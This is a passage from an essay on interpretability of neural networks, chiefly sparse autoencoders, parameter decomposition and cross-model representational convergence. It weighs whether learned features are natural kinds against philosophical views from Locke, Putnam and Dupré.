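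Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose of the explanations and the method of simplifying in advance, and counted explanations as incompatible only when they still disagreed about the algorithm or its location. This answers a pluralist who might say that different explanations serve different purposes. A better objection is that the networks are small. A function of two binary digits has only four inputs, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. Larger tasks would rule out more candidate explanations, but larger networks also allow more of them, and nobody can check them all.

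Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, and asking only that it support prediction or control. They also consider stricter criteria, and a framework in which an explanation must pass several kinds of test.

### Description length

Lewis preferred the shortest definition in the right vocabulary. Researchers can similarly choose between explanations of a network by picking the one that compresses best. Under the minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onward, the best model is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data encoded with its help.

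Length still depends on the code, though less than Lewis's trick with "F" might suggest. Let $K_1(s)$ and $K_2(s)$ be the lengths of the shortest programs that print $s$ in two general programming languages. Then

$$|K_1(s)-K_2(s)|\le c$$

where $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $s$. A language with "F" as a basic word makes one theory very short, but a speaker of the other language can add a definition of "F" once and pay no more than that. For a large amount of data the constant matters little. It can still reverse the order of two explanations of similar length. No program can compute $K$ in general, either, so researchers use narrower codes for which the guarantee fails.

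A sparse autoencoder is a rough example. Its sparsity penalty favours short descriptions of each input, but it leaves out the cost of saying which latents are active. Picking one entry from a dictionary of 4,096 takes 12 bits, while picking one from 131,072 takes 17. Suppose that the smaller dictionary needs 10 active latents for a typical input, that the larger needs 8, and that their reconstructions are equally good. The shorter description then depends on how precisely the researcher records each amount:

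| Bits for each amount | 10 latents from 4,096 | 8 latents from 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 bits | 168 bits |
| 8 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 16 | 280 bits | 264 bits |

The total must also include the dictionary, which adds very little per input when there are billions of inputs but would be decisive with only a few thousand. So the researcher's choices about how precisely to record the amounts and how much data to use can determine which dictionary counts as simpler.

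Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied the principle to autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, latents for substantial pen strokes gave the shortest total description. Latents for whole memorised digits would need too large a dictionary, and latents for tiny fragments would need too many active at once. The result is encouraging because people also describe digits by their strokes.

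Activations are a by-product of the weights, so some researchers apply the idea to the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, and defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of its behaviour per input, over the training data. Each component has one number for every weight in the network. The method searches for components that add up to the original weights, such that only a few simple ones are needed on any one input. It selects those few by using gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.

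The triangle of three features in two dimensions has a natural decomposition of this kind:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

When only A is present, the first component gives the same output as all the weights together, because the ReLU would have removed the interference with B and C anyway. If features are rare, most inputs that contain any features need only one component, but splitting the weights would have no benefit if A, B and C always occurred together.

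*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, replaces the older method's gradient estimates, partly because that method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. The new method splits each table of weights into pieces of rank one, so each piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A learned function predicts how important each piece is on a given input. Training removes the unimportant pieces by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty keeps the predicted importance low. In the triangle, any mixture of partial removals of B and C leaves the output for A unchanged. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks better than its predecessor and worked on slightly larger models.

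Rank has an advantage over counting neurons because rotating the residual stream doesn't change it. A piece that reads from one direction and writes to one direction still does so after the rotation. But researchers must choose the inputs, the tolerance for error, the weight of the penalty and which rank-one pieces to group into a single mechanism. They must also choose which tables of weights to divide. An attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between words, contains two tables that the model applies in succession with no nonlinearity between them. Researchers can multiply these into one table without changing the model's behaviour, but the method then has a different set of weights to divide.

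## Whether there is one correct division or several

Two researchers who decompose the same network can choose different dictionary sizes, penalties or tables of weights and get different parts. Perhaps only one division is correct, perhaps both are, or perhaps there is no correct division to find. Philosophers have defended each of these views about how to classify animals, plants and materials.

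Putnam's essentialism fits the view that only one classification is correct. An atom has exactly one atomic number, so it can't belong to two elements, and Putnam thought living things were much the same. On his account, "lemon" refers to a biological kind whose members share a genetic structure, whatever people believe about lemons. Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, replies that lemons share no such structure. Today's varieties come from various crosses among four ancestral species. The Meyer lemon is a cross between a citron and a hybrid of mandarin and pomelo, but it is still a lemon in ordinary language.

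### Conventionalism and promiscuous realism

John Locke gave conventionalism its classic form in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He distinguished a thing's real essence, the inner constitution that produces its other properties, from its nominal essence, the idea people attach to its name. Locke thought nobody knew the real essence of gold, so nobody could sort things by it. People sort by nominal essences instead, and these vary from person to person. A child who has noticed only gold's bright yellow colour will also call that colour in a peacock's tail "gold", while someone else will use the name only for things that are also heavy and melt in a fire.

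Chemists have since found what Locke thought was hidden, so this argument no longer works for gold. But another of his arguments doesn't rely on ignorance, because it is about watches, and a watchmaker knows exactly what is inside a watch. Some watches in Locke's day had four wheels and others five, and their balances worked in different ways. Locke held that these are different species only if people form separate ideas of them and give them separate names. He thought nature makes things alike in many respects, but people decide which respects mark a boundary. Goodman later went further, arguing that people make stars by drawing certain boundaries, much as they make constellations by grouping certain stars.

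Dupré agrees that every classification serves a purpose but denies that this makes kinds any less real. He calls his view promiscuous realism. *Promiscuous Realism* (Wilson, 1996), a critical essay, quotes him as saying that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world". *Natural kinds and biological taxa* (Dupré, 1981) includes the example of cedar. Carpenters use the name for rot-resistant wood from the genus *Cedrus*, from a juniper (the Eastern red cedar) and from a cypress (the Western red cedar). The Eastern red cedar therefore belongs with both the carpenter's cedars and the botanist's junipers, although most members of each group don't belong to the other. The carpenters' grouping reflects their interest in rot resistance, but the wood has that property regardless of their interest.

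Some philosophers object that carpentry is irrelevant because natural kinds were always supposed to be scientific kinds. Dupré answers that biologists also classify in more than one way. They use more than two dozen definitions of "species", based on ancestry, ecology, physiology or genes. Ernst Mayr's well-known definition counts populations as one species if their members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, which leaves out organisms that reproduce asexually. Other biologists define a species as a branch of the evolutionary tree, or as a lineage with its own ecological niche.

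These definitions can group the same animals differently. Several small lakes in British Columbia each contain two forms of stickleback, a larger one that feeds on the bottom and a slimmer one that eats plankton in open water. Genetic evidence suggests that the pair evolved separately in different lakes. But Howard Rundle and colleagues reported in 2000 that bottom-feeders from different lakes mate readily with each other, and much less readily with the open-water fish of their own lake. Ancestry therefore groups the fish by lake, while diet and mating group them by form. Both groupings support predictions, since a fish's lake helps predict the parts of its DNA that natural selection has not affected, and its form helps predict its body shape, food and mates.

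Dupré (1996), in a reply to Wilson also titled *Promiscuous Realism*, saw no good reason to expect that grouping organisms by evolutionary, ecological or physical similarity would produce the same groups. He allowed that it might have if populations had been more genetically isolated, or if organisms had simple structural essences as chemical elements do.

### Nested and cross-cutting divisions

Someone who believes in one correct classification can reply that biologists should record both the lake and the form of every stickleback. This gives up the idea that each animal belongs to only one kind, but it keeps a single list of kinds. The reply suits neural networks even better, because several latents are normally active at once. A latent for dogs and a latent for brown things will both be active on a brown dog, and one dictionary can contain both. Overlap within a dictionary is therefore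 harmless. What matters is how two rival dictionaries for the same layer are related:

| Relation between the dictionaries | Example | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | One has a latent for dogs, the other has latents for terriers, poodles and so on | Neither uniqueness nor reality |
| Cross-cutting | One divides dogs by breed, the other by age, and both predict equally well | Uniqueness |
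| Dependent on settings | The groups change with an arbitrary setting and predict nothing that other groups of the same size would not | Reality |

"Animal", "dog" and "terrier" can all be real kinds, as can gold and its isotopes. Groups that cut across one another are a problem for someone who wants a single list of kinds, but not for Dupré, who accepts many ways of classifying the same things. Divisions support Locke's view that people draw the boundaries between kinds only if they depend on the analyst's settings and nothing else. Finding that the divisions change with the settings is not enough to show this, because the settings may determine which real division a researcher finds. A biologist who increases a microscope's magnification sees cells instead of tissues, but the microscope didn't create the cells.

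### Stitching one dictionary into another

Bricken and colleagues had found that latents in a small dictionary often split in a larger one. A latent for Base64 text, for example, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. This is nested, and if it were all that happened, a larger dictionary would only be a more detailed version of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out whether small dictionaries also miss things altogether. It works like this:

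1. Take a latent from the larger dictionary and add it to the smaller one.
2. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent.
3. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched dictionary now counts the same information twice. Leask and colleagues call this a reconstruction latent, and swap it for the related latents in the smaller dictionary instead of adding it.

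Trying every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. This is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 if the two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

They tested eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's newer Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4. In the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error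 was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the latents they do contain can still be correct, just as a list of elements from 1700 could correctly include gold while leaving out oxygen. A realist can treat the novel latents in larger dictionaries as additions to one growing list.

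Some reconstruction latents are harder to fit into such a list because they resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while one with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

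"Blue square" nests inside both "blue" and "square", so it doesn't cut across either group. Because it has two parents, the groups form a web rather than a tree. The choice between six latents (one for each colour and each shape) and nine (one for each combination) partly reflects the penalty, but an experiment that left green triangles out of the training images could help to decide it. The dictionary of six could still represent a green triangle correctly, while the dictionary of nine would have no latent for it. If the network also handles its first green triangle correctly, the researcher has a reason to prefer the six.

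The penalty can also distort a group's boundary. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a latent for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once the dictionary has separate latents for them. Researchers call this feature absorption. The exceptions depend on which other latents the dictionary had room for, so the example supports conventionalism about the latent's boundary, though not about numbers, dates or percentages themselves.

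Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption and splitting by training several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so the smallest has to keep broad latents even when the larger ones have specific latents for the same cases. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this substantially reduces both problems, but latents still vary between training runs. Because the training method encourages a hierarchy in the dictionary, finding one there is also weaker evidence of a hierarchy in the network.

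### Dividing the Einstein latent

Canonical units would have to be indivisible as well as complete. To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from a few entries in a new dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, and it used four on average.

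One latent responds to Albert Einstein. Its direction decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Some decompositions look less tidy, such as that of a latent for the Android operating system, which breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

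Leask and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini could pick out a latent from five candidates, given only descriptions of its meta-latents. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate. The larger dictionary's latents therefore seem to be built partly from groupings that a smaller dictionary learns independently.

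The meta-SAE explains only about 55% of the variation among the latents' directions. The list for Einstein is also incomplete, because it distinguishes him from Max Planck, another famous German scientist, only by the capital E. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent's direction may be noise, or it may represent what is particular to Einstein.

Even a perfect decomposition of the latent would not show that it is unreal, just as gold is still real even though its atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. When the Base64 latent splits, each new latent activates on some of the inputs that activated the old one, much as each isotope of gold includes some of its atoms. The meta-SAE instead divides the latent's direction into components, as a physicist divides an atom into particles, and leaves the set of inputs unchanged. Both results count against the claim that latents are the smallest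 units, but not against the claim that a latent is a natural kind.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a unit atomic if explanations treat it as basic at the level of detail the researcher has chosen, and so give up on absolute smallest units. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts at that level must leave some concepts out or make them share a latent, while one with more will have idle or duplicate latents. Their position, like that of Williams and colleagues, is close to Dupré's. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. In their tests, where a single latent had to identify things like a review's sentiment or a text's language, the best size varied by dataset.

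### Different latents from the same data

A researcher may have a good reason to want a large dictionary, but no reason to prefer one random seed (the number that determines an autoencoder's starting weights) to another. So if two autoencoders that differ only in their seeds learn different latents, the difference can't reflect anyone's purpose.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers had to pair them up before they could compare them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose these are the similarities between two latents in one dictionary and two in another:

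| | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Starting with the most similar pair, A and C, leaves B and D, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65.

Every latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents by this standard. The figure was 30% for a larger dictionary, with 131,000 latents, for Llama 3 8B. They also trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other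 eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a model used it to predict which passages would activate the latent. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. By the standard of prediction, the latent for country names is a candidate kind that the other autoencoder missed. Because each autoencoder has a limited number of latents, two of them may learn different features that are all real.

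The overlap also fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input, than for two types that use a sparsity penalty. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found close counterparts for 94% of latents when they compared dictionaries of equal size. They used a sparsity penalty and mostly smaller dictionaries, and they compared only decoder directions.

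Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a list of the features that the network "truly" uses. One autoencoder can miss latents that another finds, so a single autoencoder's dictionary can't be treated as complete. But their conclusion about the network goes further than this evidence, because an unreliable method could produce different dictionaries even if the network had only one true set of features.

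### Whether the method is to blame

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that better training can make autoencoders agree. It begins with a theorem that assumes every activation is a combination of at most $k$ entries from some fixed dictionary, and that no two such combinations produce the same activation. Given enough varied data, any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and fits perfectly must have the same entries, apart from their order and scale. In the triangle of features A, B and C, the second assumption holds for $k=1$, because the three arrows point along different lines. It fails for $k=2$ if amounts can be negative, because A and B together give the same point as minus C.

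The theorem supports the realist only in part. It shows that a correct list would be unique if there were one, but it assumes that the network's activations come from such a list.

Song and colleagues also made artificial data from features they had chosen. When the dictionary had as many entries as there were features, TopK autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. When the dictionary had 160 entries for 80 features, the average similarity to the true features was still 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. A dictionary with spare entries can represent the same feature in several slightly different ways, and each run learns its own version. Two runs can therefore produce different dictionaries even when a correct list of features exists and both have come close to it.

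Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.80 between runs for the best TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M. This is not directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose report, because a high average can include many poorly matched pairs. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40, the average would still be 0.80. But the difference in measures probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Song and colleagues compared two runs, about 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model judged the descriptions within those pairs to be much closer in meaning than those within the other pairs. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Song and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave the highest consistency, so their figure shows what is possible rather than what is typical.

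Consistency is evidence about the network only if the method doesn't impose it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect this is partly why another group found similar latents in neighbouring layers. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka autoencoder seven times and kept the latents that mattered most to Gemma 2's predictions, ending with a core of 197 out of about 65,000. But they copied the core's encoder directions from each round to the next and froze them, so the later rounds did not discover these latents independently, although it is informative that the 197 stayed useful.

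### Stable latents and shared regions

The largest test of seeds so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, using a similarity of 0.7 between decoder directions. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Other types of autoencoder gave different results:

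| Type | Active latents per input | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Hierarchical TopK, which trains for several levels of sparsity at once | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The most stable type of dictionary also gives the least accurate reconstructions, so choosing a dictionary for stability alone could leave out part of what the network represents. Song and colleagues instead found TopK the most consistent, but they used a different model and measure and tuned each type separately, so the two rankings may not be comparable.

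Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were rarer and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the latents were stable, but automated descriptions of them could still score well. A good description is therefore not enough support for treating the country names in Supreme Court citations as a category. The control is also among the better evidence against a thorough conventionalism, because if stability came only from the autoencoder and its settings, it should have persisted when the researchers replaced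 the trained network with a random one.

The individual directions of unstable latents rarely reappeared from run to run, but the regions of activation space they covered were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features directions of their own and put another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

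This suggests a compromise in which the region is real but the choice of directions within it is a convention, much as the prime meridian is a convention but the shape of the Earth is not. But the artificial example supports a different reading equally well, since the 20 features in the plane were real and the autoencoders couldn't separate them. The regions in GPT-2 are also much larger than a plane. They cover roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so knowing that an unstable latent belongs to such a region doesn't narrow down its direction much.

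Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much a single setting can matter. They trained three TopK autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70m for each of three values of $k$, the number of active latents per input. At $k = 64$, 64% of latents appeared in all three runs, compared with 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ were almost never active, but only about 16% of the others were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so a description with 256 active latents is barely sparse, and the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement there. The drop therefore counts more against choosing $k = 256$ than against the latents that recur at $k = 64$.

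Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur across runs. They had expected isolated latents to be the most stable, because every run would have to find them. The result could have been an illusion, since in a crowded area almost any direction will be near some other, so they checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost none. The stable latents therefore match in membership as well as direction. The three runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made matching easier.

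### Looking for rival divisions

None of these findings is a clear case of cross-cutting. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, comes closest to claiming one. Its dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, and it describes them as "different but equally valid decompositions". But "valid" there refers to reconstruction and sparsity, and two dictionaries can be equal on both while one is much better for predicting or controlling what the network does.

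A low similarity between two latents doesn't show how the groups they pick out are related. Suppose one run divides punctuation into commas, full stops and question marks, while another divides it into punctuation in citations, in lists and in dialogue. The two divisions cut across each other, but a matching algorithm would show only that the latents differ. A researcher could learn more by comparing when the latents are active, then testing how well each set predicts the network's later computation and steers its output. The researcher could also compare both sets with an arbitrary division, such as whether a punctuation mark falls at an odd or even position in the text.

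If one of the two divisions did better on every test, a realist could call it the correct one. If both did equally well and clearly beat the arbitrary division, Dupré would be right that the layer has more than one correct division. If neither beat the arbitrary division, the latents would be nominal essences in Locke's sense.

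## Features that recur across networks

The last few comparisons used dictionaries that each described one network, but a realist can also compare networks that were trained separately. Nobody tells a network which features to learn, and each network starts from its own random weights. If many of them still learn the same unit, it is hard to believe that the observer invented it. But this argument is only strong if nothing other than a real division would have produced the agreement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists representations that recur across models among the behaviours that a theory of deep learning has to explain. A division in the world is one possible cause of this recurrence.

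### Two lists of birds

Biologists have had the same argument about species. In 1928 Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea and distinguished 137 species. Local people had 136 names for them, because one name covered two similar warblers. Mayr took the match as evidence that species exist in nature rather than only in ornithologists' classifications.

A sceptic can reply that Mayr and his hosts may have agreed because they were alike as observers, starting with their eyes. People everywhere agree that a pure yellow light looks the same as the right mixture of red and green light, because human colour vision relies on only three types of cell, but a spectrometer can distinguish the two. Shared needs can also produce agreement, since hunters and collectors both have reasons to tell birds apart. People with different customs can classify animals differently. The anthropologist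 Ralph Bulmer reported in 1967 that the Kalam, another people of New Guinea, do not count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird.

Mayr had better evidence for these groups than the names. The birds mostly mate within them, which does not depend on human eyesight. The nearest equivalent in a network would be evidence that its later layers process the members of a group in the same way.

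The sceptic's reply is stronger for networks. Two language models usually have the same kinds of layers and are trained by similar methods to predict the next token, on much of the same internet text. Researchers also often examine both with the same tool.

### Recurring neurons and latents

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that analogous features form in different networks. Their main examples were detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, both found in four image classifiers with different designs. Almost any system that recognises objects in photographs needs to find edges and curves, so these examples are weak evidence that more specific features also recur. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a broader 2023 study of "Rosetta Neurons" found units for similar visual concepts in vision models with different architectures,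 tasks and training data.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across language models. They compared groups of five models that differed only in their random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, they calculated how closely each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other models. They counted a neuron as universal if its best matches were much closer than its best matches after a random rotation of the other models' axes. Only 1 to 5% of neurons met this standard, and those usually had a clear interpretation.

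The figure is low for models with the same design and the same training data, but it may understate the agreement. Suppose one network has a neuron for all cars, and another divides the same cars equally among $m$ neurons. If every neuron is simply on or off and cars are rare, the correlation between the general neuron and any one of the specific neurons is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

The value is 0.71 for two specific neurons and 0.32 for ten. A search for one-to-one matches would probably miss the ten, even though the groupings are nested.

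Sparse autoencoders might find units that match better across networks. Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different language models by the correlation of their activations, and found that the paired sets were arranged more similarly than chance would explain. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, mention a newer approach, the universal sparse autoencoder, which learns one dictionary for several vision models. Some of the agreement comes from the method itself, because every model has to use the same dictionary. It would be more informative to find that a latent calculated from one model's activations predicts when the same latent is active in another model.

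### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Most of the recent evidence about convergence concerns whole layers. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things, because they treat pictures and text as different shadows of the same world.

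Their main measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, works like this:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and record the activations.
3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. For its caption, find the ten most similar captions.
4. Count how many of the ten pictures belong to the ten captions, and average the share over all the pictures.

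Koepke and colleagues get a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher.

Even a perfect score would not show that two networks have the same features. Let each row of a table $X$ hold one layer's activations on one input, and let $R$ be a rotation. The dot products between inputs are the same before and after the rotation:

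$$(XR)(XR)^{\mathsf T}=XRR^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}=XX^{\mathsf T}$$

All distances between inputs therefore stay the same, and each input keeps the same neighbours, even though the neurons in the rotated layer need not match any in the original. The hypothesis is about how networks arrange their inputs, so it would support the claim that they group the same things together, but not that they use the same units to do so.

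Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one layer with those in another. If the activations of two unrelated layers each spread evenly over $r$ directions, their expected CKA on $n$ inputs is $r/(n-1)$, which is 0.29 for 300 directions and 1,024 inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs to choose from.

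Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and recalculating the best score each time. They then set a threshold $\tau$ near the top of the shuffled scores, so that unrelated layers would exceed it no more than 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.30, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.40 to 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall layout.

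Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of pictures and those of their captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the measure can detect agreement at that scale. The overlap between pictures and captions stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which keeps the comparison coarse.

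They illustrate the disagreement with cars. A vision model may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. These groupings cut across each other, as lake and form do for the sticklebacks. The disagreement is not just noise, since six language models arranged the items within a category in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. The two groupings are better evidence for Dupré's pluralism than the differences between dictionaries were, because each recurs among models of its own type. But they come from different networks that learned from different material, so they are not rival divisions of a single layer.

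The trend with ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continues on two measures that Huh and colleagues used, which are closer to next-word prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how similar they are. The paper therefore compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Agreement on which links belong to the tree survived calibration and generally rose with model size. Agreement fell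 when the links also had to have similar lengths. In the moderate setting of this test, a link twice as long in one model as in the other adds almost nothing to the agreement score.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to different standards of agreement. A spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the tree is a less global test than it looks. They also criticise the calibration. For one family of language models, it changed the trend in CKA from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When they compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

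The lack of agreement on distances matters least for natural kinds, because two zoologists can agree on which animals are tigers while disagreeing about how much tigers resemble lions. The fall in neighbour overlap is more serious because it concerns which things belong together. Image models and text models seem to share broad categories, but so far there is little evidence that they share finer ones.

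### Natural latents

These experiments measure agreement but don't show when to expect it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study mathematically when one observer can be sure that another observer's latent variables contain the same information as their own. A latent variable, in the statistician's sense, is one that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. It need not be an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

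Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Mediation:}\quad &P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\\ \text{Redundancy:}\quad &\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\end{aligned}$$

Mediation means that someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part from the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one, and any sizeable region is enough to measure it.

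Take a coin with an unknown bias and flip it 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because anyone who knows it gains nothing from the first batch when predicting the second. It satisfies redundancy only approximately. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx0.014$$

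Either batch therefore usually gives the bias to within about 0.03, but never its exact value.

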